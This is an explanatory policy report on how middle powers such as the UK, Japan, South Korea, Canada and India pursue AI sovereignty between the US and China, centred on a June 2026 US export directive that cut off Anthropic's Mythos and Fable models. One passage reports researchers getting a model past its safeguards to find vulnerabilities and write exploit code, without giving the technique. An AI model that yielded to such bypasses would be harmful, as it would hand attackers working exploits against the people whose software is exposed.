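# AI strategies of middle powers: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Taiwan and others between the United States and China

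## Which countries are AI middle powers, and how is their strength measured?

An AI middle power is a state that has an advanced economy or significant influence as a regulator, but is home to none of the companies building the world's most capable artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan are the standard examples, and lists often add India, France, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Companies that build the most capable AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, and their best general-purpose systems are called frontier models. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power that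 frontier AI needs, based on June 2025 data. Their companies have also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

Everyone else depends on them to some degree, and this became visible in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

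Many governments had started to prepare for something like this. They speak of "sovereign AI", loosely meaning AI capability that a state can control and keep running without another state's permission. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one government-backed project with this aim in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. How far any of these projects can succeed depends on where the country stands in the chain of industries behind an AI model.

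### The AI stack

Policy writers call that chain the AI stack. Energy is the bottom layer, since data centres use very large amounts of electricity. No country dominates this layer, and a state with cheap power can use it to attract data centres.

Several separate industries produce AI chips. Nvidia, in California, leads in design. Its graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, appear in 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Nvidia has no chip factories, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. TSMC buys lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, from the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet type that the most advanced chips require. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside each processor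 and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that one of them can block everybody else, though owning one does not automatically give a government bargaining power.

Most users rent this hardware from cloud companies, especially the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), which operate very large data centres. Processing power, whether rented or owned, is called compute.

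Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, they pass enormous quantities of text and other data through the chips and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, until its predictions improve. SK Telecom trained a Korean model with 519 billion parameters for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, and that model is well short of the frontier. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each request takes little compute, but users send requests continuously, so even a country that trains no models needs compute, whether its own or someone else's.

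Most frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests. This is why Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable everywhere at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and modify the model, and keep using it whatever the developer or its government later decides. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, France's Mistral models and Alibaba's Qwen. Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 test in which British and American government evaluators tried models on a simulated corporate network where a full break-in took 32 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American closed models.

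Applications, the products people use, are the top layer. Companies in almost any country can build them, and almost all of these companies build on somebody else's model.

### Four ways to define a middle power

The term "middle power" is much older than AI, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. One tradition ranks states by material capability, measured by economy, population and armed forces, and counts those below the great powers as middle powers. Since the end of the Cold War, academics and other experts have called 53 countries middle powers. Eight of the 53, including the UK, France, Japan and India, have also been called great powers.

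Another tradition defines a middle power by its conduct, such as mediating, building coalitions and working through international institutions. Canada is the model case, while Taiwan barely qualifies because most states do not recognise it and it has no seat at the United Nations. Some scholars go by how governments describe themselves. Louis St. Laurent, a post-war Canadian prime minister, spoke of "a power of the middle rank", and Kevin Rudd claimed "middle power diplomacy" for Australia in 2008. Self-description is poor evidence of strength, but it shows what role a government would like to play.

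For AI, it is more useful to define middle powers by economic position. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity lets it affect how others deploy models. They write that each such state has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Their definition does not require wealth, because that would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the sample.

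Their test for a frontier developer is whether a company headquartered in the country had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 30 July 2026. This is the threshold for frontier models in California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release their own models, but outside estimates put both below the threshold. The rule is workable, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the model's ability. Better training methods can produce a stronger model from fewer operations, so a company could in principle reach the frontier without crossing the threshold, or cross it and still lag behind.

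The UK is harder to classify, but it counts as a middle power because it does not have the final say over the models developed by Google DeepMind in London. Google, a Californian company under American law, owns DeepMind and decides where its work goes, including the Gemini models, and who may buy the result. Control of the developer is a better test than the location of its headquarters, which, read literally, would take Britain off the list. Britain is still unusually well placed for a middle power, since it has the researchers, the tax on their salaries and some legal reach over the laboratory.

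Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four options for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with others, or hedge among suppliers. It describes the UAE as having aligned with a superpower. The UAE has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure and will host a one-gigawatt data centre cluster for Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI and its partners. It therefore fits Schwab's definition of a middle power but fits poorly with Tran's. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes "technological swing states", middle powers with both technological capacity and the freedom to move between Washington and Beijing, and uses South Korea, Singapore and India as its cases.

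India is a middle power in AI because no Indian company trains frontier models, although it has a great power's population and nuclear weapons, and some lists rank it as one. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) examines India and the UAE and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China as a result. If two countries with such different resources both lack full control, the label "middle power" is a poor guide to a country's strength, which governments and newspapers judge by rankings instead.

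### How a ranking is made

The best documented measure of countries' AI strength comes from Stanford University's AI Index team, which publishes an annual report and a tool for comparing countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) explains the method for the 2024 edition, which covered 36 countries with 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars.

The calculation begins by putting every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

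score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023 private investors put $67.22 billion into AI in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. The United States therefore scores 100 on that indicator, and China scores about 12, assuming the lowest country received almost nothing. Every other country scores below China. Stanford then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights between 0 and 10, and Stanford uses the median as the default: 10 for research and development, 8 for the economy, 6 for infrastructure, 4 for policy and governance, 2 each for responsible AI, education and public opinion, and 1 for diversity.

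Multiplying the two sets of weights gives each indicator's share of the index total. The number of notable machine-learning models a country produces and its median internet download speed each count for about 3.7 per cent. Simply having a national AI strategy counts for 4.4 per cent, as does the number of AI laws passed. These weights help to explain Britain's third place for 2023. The UK led the world in AI degree programmes taught in English and in mentions of AI in parliament, and it scored 60.21 on the policy sub-index, close behind the United States at 63.14. On the innovation sub-index, the United States scored 79.20, while Japan came fourth with 16.96.

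Weights matter most when countries stand close together. Take three imaginary countries and only three of the pillars:

| | Research (weight 10) | Economy (weight 8) | Infrastructure | Total if infrastructure weighs 6 | Total if infrastructure weighs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 20 | 15 | 27.1 | 26.2 |
| Country B | 25 | 30 | 25 | 26.7 | 26.5 |
| Country C | 15 | 25 | 45 | 25.8 | 27.3 |

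Country A's first total is (10×40 + 8×20 + 6×15) / 24, or 27.1, and the order is A, B, C. If the weight of infrastructure rises from 6 to 7, all three countries tie, and at 8 the order becomes C, B, A, even though the countries themselves have not changed. Better data alone could justify a higher weight, because Fattorini and colleagues limited it to 6 for lack of figures on such things as data centres.

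The 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked the UK third and India fourth for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and, according to AI Spectrum India, cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23. Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's Global AI rankings* reports that the new edition placed the UK sixth and India seventh for 2023. Each country therefore fell three places for the same year, though revised data may account for part of the shift.

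### What the rankings give for the main countries

In 2024, the newest year in the Stanford tool, the United States scores 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. South Korea follows with 17.24 and the UK with 16.64. Aigazine, a weaker source, gives Japan 16.04 and Canada 15.56, and The Hitavada's *India* (2025) places Singapore between the UK and Japan. South Korea leads Canada by less than two points, while the United States leads China by almost 42. Stanford HAI promised in *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026) to update the tool by the end of 2026.

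The Global AI Index of Tortoise Media, a British news company, covers 83 countries under three headings: implementation, innovation and investment. Chatham House puts the number of indicators at 83, while Fattorini and colleagues count 122 and note that Tortoise does not publish all its data, so others cannot recalculate the results. A third list, Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), is an opinion piece that ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building in factories, ports and hospitals. It places China first and the United States tenth.

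| | Stanford, 2023 data (2024 edition) | Stanford, 2024 data (2025 edition) | Tortoise, 2024 | Fierce Network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 5th | 4th | outside top ten |
| South Korea | 7th | 4th | 6th | 2nd |
| Japan | 9th | score 16.04 | 11th | 7th |
| Canada | outside top ten | score 15.56 | 8th | outside top ten |
| Singapore | 10th | between UK and Japan | 3rd | 4th |
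| Taiwan | not covered | – | – | 8th |
| India | 4th | 3rd | 10th | outside top ten |
| UAE | 5th | – | 20th | outside top ten |

For the same year, Tortoise ranks Singapore ahead of the UK and the UK ahead of South Korea, while Stanford ranks the three in the opposite order. The UAE is fifth in one column and twentieth in another. Adjusting for population also changes the order. When Stanford calculated its 2023 figures per person, Luxembourg came first, Singapore second and the United States third. The table shows little more than that the UK, South Korea and Singapore are near the top of a closely matched group. When officials announce that their country has risen from sixth to fourth, the change is probably noise.

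Single measures avoid the problem of choosing weights but capture less. The United States had 61 notable models in 2023 and China had 15. The two countries hold 90 per cent of compute, leaving a tenth for all other countries combined. On these measures, the differences among middle powers look small compared with their distance from the leaders.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is a catalogue of projects, with no scores or ranks. To be included, a project needs a formal government instrument, such as a law or a contract, and a material contribution, and it must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes press releases about "strategic partnerships" and projects from before December 2022.

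By mid-2026 India had 11 projects, more than any other country. India, South Korea, the UK and Taiwan were among the handful with working programmes in all three of compute, models and data, the first measure here on which Taiwan is among the leaders. Investment is far more concentrated than projects, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90 per cent of the disclosed total, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. At least a few of the projects added in the index's August update are older ones that the researchers had not listed before. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, gives 139 projects for the version of April 2026. The August update has 45 more, but governments launched only 41 in the whole first half of the year.

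### What the numbers miss

Foreign ownership is the largest gap in these measures. Fattorini and colleagues mention DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, when explaining Britain's high place for 2023. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project in the CNAS catalogue, runs on Oracle's cloud and more than 4,000 Nvidia processors. CNAS does record foreign partners. More than three-fifths of its projects disclose one, and four-fifths of these involve an American company, so about half of the catalogued "sovereign" AI projects have a declared American participant. The true share may be higher, because some projects may not disclose their partners. CNAS also finds that 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model build on Meta's Llama. It argues that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer of the technology.

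None of Stanford's 42 indicators measures whether someone abroad can withdraw the AI a country uses. Two countries with equal scores may be in very different positions if one runs its hospitals on open-weight models in its own data centres and the other rents a closed model from a company in California. Before June 2026, an analyst could treat such a withdrawal as a remote possibility.

The ranking also measures chokepoints poorly. The infrastructure pillar in the 2024 edition includes semiconductor exports, but the trade category it uses covers diodes, transistors and light-sensitive devices, so the figure is of little use for judging trade in AI processors. It counts the value of a country's exports, not whether customers could buy the same goods elsewhere, so the Netherlands gets no extra credit for ASML's monopoly. The ranking omits Taiwan, whose factories make the chips that every ranked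 country depends on.

The investment totals in the CNAS index combine figures from official roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending, because the underlying documents do not reliably separate them. CNAS warns that announced projects may never happen. The same money can also be counted twice. The University of Cape Town is building a computing facility with a grant of about $4.2 million, which is part of an international partnership worth $78.1 million. CNAS lists the two figures separately and cautions that the larger one is not the project's budget. Adding them would count the grant twice, and crediting the whole partnership to South Africa would overstate the country's investment. Double counting is also a risk for European projects, since the EU and a member state often pay for one machine and each announces it.

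In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Mulani (2026) tries to measure two qualities the rankings leave out, autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to sustain them through a shock). The study judges 12 countries and blocs on both, across six parts of the supply chain (energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals). These judgements are harder to reduce to one number than patents or download speeds, but they are closer to what a government needs to know when deciding what to build or buy.

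## How did national AI plans move from research funding to sovereignty?

In their first national AI plans, written between 2017 and 2021, governments treated AI as a promising branch of science and funded researchers, with little thought for autonomy or resilience. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they began to buy computing power, test models for dangers and train models in their own languages. Since 2025 they have defended much of this spending as insurance against losing access to foreign technology, and a US order caused such a loss in June 2026.

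### Research money and open markets, 2017 to 2021

Canada and Japan published the first two national AI plans in March 2017. Canada gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation, which supported institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto and recruited professors. Japan drew up a three-phase roadmap for bringing AI into industry, health care and transport. China announced in July that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many other governments produced plans over the next eighteen months.

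| | Date | Announced money | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | March 2017 | C$125 million over five years | Three institutes, research chairs |
| Japan | March 2017 | No single figure | Industrial roadmap, joint work by state research centres |
| Singapore | May 2017 | S$150 million over five years | National research and training programme |
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion by 2022 | Research institutes, data sharing |
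| United Kingdom | April 2018 | Up to £950 million, partly from industry and universities | PhD places, a data-ethics centre |
| South Korea | May 2018 | 2.2 trillion won over five years | Graduate schools, 5,000 specialists |

The totals range from under US$100 million in Canada to about US$2 billion in South Korea, but they are not strictly comparable because the British figure includes private money and existing budgets. Nearly every government funded talent and research institutes, and most added a code of ethics or an advisory body. In 2019, 42 countries adopted a common set of AI principles drafted at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

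These budgets look small now, but they suited the technology of the time. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips, hardware that a good university department could have afforded. SK Telecom's recent Korean model took more than 2,600 times as many chip-days, on far faster chips.

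The plans therefore assumed, reasonably, that researchers would go on publishing their best ideas and that anyone with money could buy chips or rent them from a cloud company. They also assumed that skilled people were the scarce input, so a country that trained enough of them would get its share of the industry. France was a partial exception. Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament whose report preceded the French plan, argued that Europe needed its own capacity to avoid depending on American and Chinese platforms.

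### Compute, safety and language models after ChatGPT

The open market in chips had begun to close before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. AI research also became less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the hardware and computation used to train it. A country's researchers could now be excellent and still be unable to reproduce the leading systems, because they lacked both the technical details and the computing hardware.

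Compute became central to the plans. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$2 billion for it, sixteen times the budget of the country's entire 2017 AI strategy. That spring, India approved an AI mission with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, built around a shared pool of more than 10,000 GPUs. Britain had announced £900 million in March 2023 for a supercomputer and an AI research facility, but a later government shelved part of the funding.

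Governments had treated safety as a matter of ethical principles, but now they began to test models themselves. In November 2023 Britain created the first AI safety institute, a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore soon followed. Language models were the third addition to national plans. Developers had trained the early chatbots mostly on English text, so the chatbots worked less well for speakers of Korean, Thai or Malay and often cost them more per sentence. Singapore put S$70 million into models for South-East Asian languages, and Taiwan adapted Meta's Llama to traditional Chinese.

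At this stage most governments were still trying to catch up with a market. They worried about missing the economic gains and about models that covered little of their languages and laws. Few planned for the possibility that the US government would stop American companies from selling to them.

### The turn to sovereignty

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It restricted exports of AI chips and was the first US measure to worry friendly governments. The rule divided countries into three groups. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan among the 18 trusted partners, which also included South Korea, Taiwan and the UK. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China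 and Russia, could import almost none of these chips. All other countries faced a national quota on imported processing power, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls unprecedented. The standard quota for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Singapore, Israel, India and the UAE were in the middle group, as were 17 of the EU's 27 members. The rule also put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations under export control for the first time, but it did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration announced its repeal on 13 May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. No country reached its quota, but the middle group had seen that Washington was willing to ration computing power among friendly states.

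Governments were by then presenting AI spending as a question of independence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the main programmes. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres for training models, called "gigafactories". South Korea had domestic consortia compete for support under a Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. Japan selected Noetra, a venture with 44 corporate and institutional investors, to build models for robots and factories. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still cut off Noetra's hardware supply.

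### The directive of 12 June 2026

The order that showed this dependence in practice arose from a dispute over hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations an early version of Mythos through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released two models built on the same system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public.

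Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern could use the models, and that he threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for violations.

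The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. A company can usually tell which country a request comes from, but an internet address or a credit card does not reveal the user's citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everybody, including Americans, which it did within hours. Customers could still use its older, less capable models, but some businesses had already built Fable into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

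The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified this. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the government's case from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, who said that officials asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that a standard this strict would halt new releases across the industry.

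Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that test is sound, foreign intelligence services could have got everything the reported technique offered elsewhere, and the order kept a useful product from allies for little gain in security. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The test also would not show whether someone might later find a broader bypass, which the company considers likely.

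### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable to everyone. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Every organisation on it was American, so Canada's own cyber defenders still could not use Mythos, although a Canadian engineer at an approved US company could.

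Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and compute. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for access to Mythos on 1 July, while Anthropic and US officials discussed whom to readmit.

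OpenAI faced similar limits without an export order. The White House asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 before the launch, and the model went first to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them". The limits ended in early July. A White House official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had never needed permission. That is hard to reconcile with a government-approved customer list, and the distinction between a request and a requirement hardly matters to customers abroad. An informal request also gives customers very little to challenge in an American court, where one customer challenged a formal order in June.

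### Is using a model an export?

US export law was written for things that cross borders, such as machines, blueprints and source code. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States hands controlled technology to a foreigner there. A Fable user receives only the model's answers, and the model itself stays on its servers.

For years the Commerce Department treated such services as outside its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

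Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department had never used it before. The second lets officials tell a single company, by private letter and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence because military intelligence services in certain countries might obtain its goods. Neither provision fits the letter well. The second concerns particular users in particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a hospital in Toronto and an army unit in Beijing.

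The government's best argument is that access gradually gives away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own system on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If that risk does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a chatbot one. Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and thinks that some dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would support a ban on those answers better than a ban on every foreign user.

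An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick attributing the decision to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. He did not concede any limit on the department's powers, so a future secretary could try to impose the same controls by letter again.

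### What the allies did

The order came three days before the Group of Seven (G7) leaders met at Évian, France. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed nobody but called the episode a result of "over-reliance on certain models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Newsday reports that President Macron of France pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep the best AI for itself. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an account by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research body, in which Macron also warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

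Close cooperation did not spare South Korea, the EU or Britain from the cutoff. South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Glasswing, as Park (2026) reports in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The EU negotiated for weeks over Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic offered access, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before release, a minister told the House of Lords in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but British customers were still cut off. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report that the British government asked for an exemption and had "zero chance" of getting one, though this rests on a single unnamed source close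 to President Trump.

At Évian, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. This would be better for the allies than a blanket ban, but the United States would still decide who counted as a partner. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, complained that Europe was already a trusted partner (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

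Some observers think the Europeans drew the wrong lesson. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was probably a response to a security problem and certainly not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The facts support Christakis on the motive, since Americans lost the models too and the controls lasted 18 days. But a government planning its hospitals or power grid has to consider what another state can do as well as what it intends, because an ally can lose access even when nobody meant to cut it off.

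Whether the shock changed what governments spend is less clear. The British government responded in the Lords by listing commitments worth £1.6 billion. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories with at most €10 billion of public money, and Brookings judges that the EU's public commitment had shrunk since early 2025. The move to sovereignty was under way well before June, and the directive has so far strengthened the case for it more than it has raised spending.

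### Weaponized interdependence and the GPS precedent

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power as "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system for international bank payments, which disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure.

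Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI and treat the June order as a chokepoint closing. The theory fits well here because a few American companies serve customers everywhere and the US government can give them orders. The panopticon, meaning surveillance through those same companies, is also conceivable. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and in June it promised to notify US officials of significant misuse patterns. Nobody has shown that the US government uses these arrangements to watch allied governments, but a foreign ministry that sends its drafts to an American model has to consider the possibility.

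The theory explains the letter's purpose less well. Farrell and Newman were explaining how a state uses a hub to coerce another state, but Lutnick's letter made demands on Anthropic, not on Paris or Seoul. The chokepoint is also weaker than SWIFT, because a bank gains little from a payment network that other banks do not use, whereas a company can switch to a somewhat worse model and still get most of its work done. The embargo also hurts US interests. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the same administration has been urging other countries to adopt American AI.

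Satellite navigation shows how allies may respond over a longer period. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS network. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances between allies are never fully credible, and that doubts should be greater for AI because private companies own it. Europe paid for Galileo even though Washington had never switched GPS off for its allies, whereas access to AI has already been interrupted.

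The GPS story is good evidence that allies will want an alternative, but it doesn't show that they can afford one at the frontier of AI. Galileo took about 17 years from proposal to first services, and it was still worth having because the task of telling a receiver where it is had not changed. Frontier AI changes much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. Over five years that multiplies the cost by between 32 and about 525, so a state that budgets for today's best model will be far behind when it finishes. A backup is also harder to maintain in AI. A navigation receiver can combine American and European satellites at almost no extra cost, while a hospital that keeps a second AI model in reserve has to test and maintain both.

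The cheapest alternative at present is an open-weight model, and the strongest of these are Chinese. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but Beijing could withhold the next generation, leaving countries that relied on them with increasingly outdated models. Woodward and Rogoyski, again drawing on the Peterson Institute, suggest that China might do so if someone used its models to attack Chinese interests. Compliance Week notes that Beijing has had rules on the release of AI models since 2023 and would need to add little to them to restrict releases.

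## What is the United Kingdom trying to achieve?

British governments have wanted workers and hospitals to adopt AI quickly, foreign companies to build data centres, and British start-ups to grow into large firms. Since 2025 they have also wanted some AI capability that no other state can switch off, though they have not tried to build a full alternative to American systems, as the EU did in satellite navigation with Galileo. Fast adoption and new data centres depend mostly on American companies, which conflicts with the goal of having capability that other states cannot control.

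| Policy | Promise | Position at last count | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Ten-year plan for research, adoption and regulation | Overtaken by the 2025 plan | No single budget |
| White paper, March 2023 | Existing regulators instead of an AI law | Still the approach in January 2026 | Small grants to regulators |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | 50 actions | 38 met by January 2026, on the government's count | More than £2 billion |
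| AI Hardware Plan, June 2026 | Finance and buy British chips | Announced | £1.1 billion |
| Budget package, October 2026 | Biosecurity, cyber defence, company stakes | Announced | More than £700 million |

### Research and light regulation, 2021 to 2023

The Conservative government's 2021 strategy aimed to make Britain "a global AI superpower" by funding research and skills, spreading AI to every region and settling how to govern it. It was weak on hardware. An official review in March 2023 found that Britain had fallen from third in the world for supercomputing in 2005 to tenth.

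In a white paper the same month, ministers set out five principles for regulating AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to contest decisions) and asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply them. They argued that a new law would go out of date and might drive companies away. Labour promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but its progress report of January 2026 lists only guidance, trial schemes and grants, such as £3.6 million to help regulators learn about AI.

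Neither document did much to get AI into use. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, says Britain has strengths in research and people, and urges the government to work on the practical barriers to using AI.

### The Action Plan and the compute target

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He proposed a twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030, special zones for data centres and a state unit to back British AI companies. In its response to the plan, the UK government distinguished countries that make AI breakthroughs from those that import them, and promised that Britain would be among the makers. The June 2025 spending review set aside more than £2 billion for the plan,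 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published a year after the plan's launch, reports that the department had met 38 of the 50 commitments. It also reports that AI tools were helping to read a third of NHS chest X-rays and that industry partners had delivered more than a million short AI courses. But the department assessed its own progress, and its count gives a newly founded unit the same credit as a working service. The same update lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the jobs still to do. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) covers the department as a whole and is not an audit of the plan.

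Progress on compute is easier to check. A companion sheet of figures, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), puts British AI compute at 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 and 21 in 2025, against a target of 420 for 2030. Most of the increase came from one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. To reach the target, capacity has to grow by about 82 per cent a year for five years. That is fast for a public programme, but Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier costs to grow faster, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so Britain could meet its target and still be further from the frontier in 2030 than it is now.

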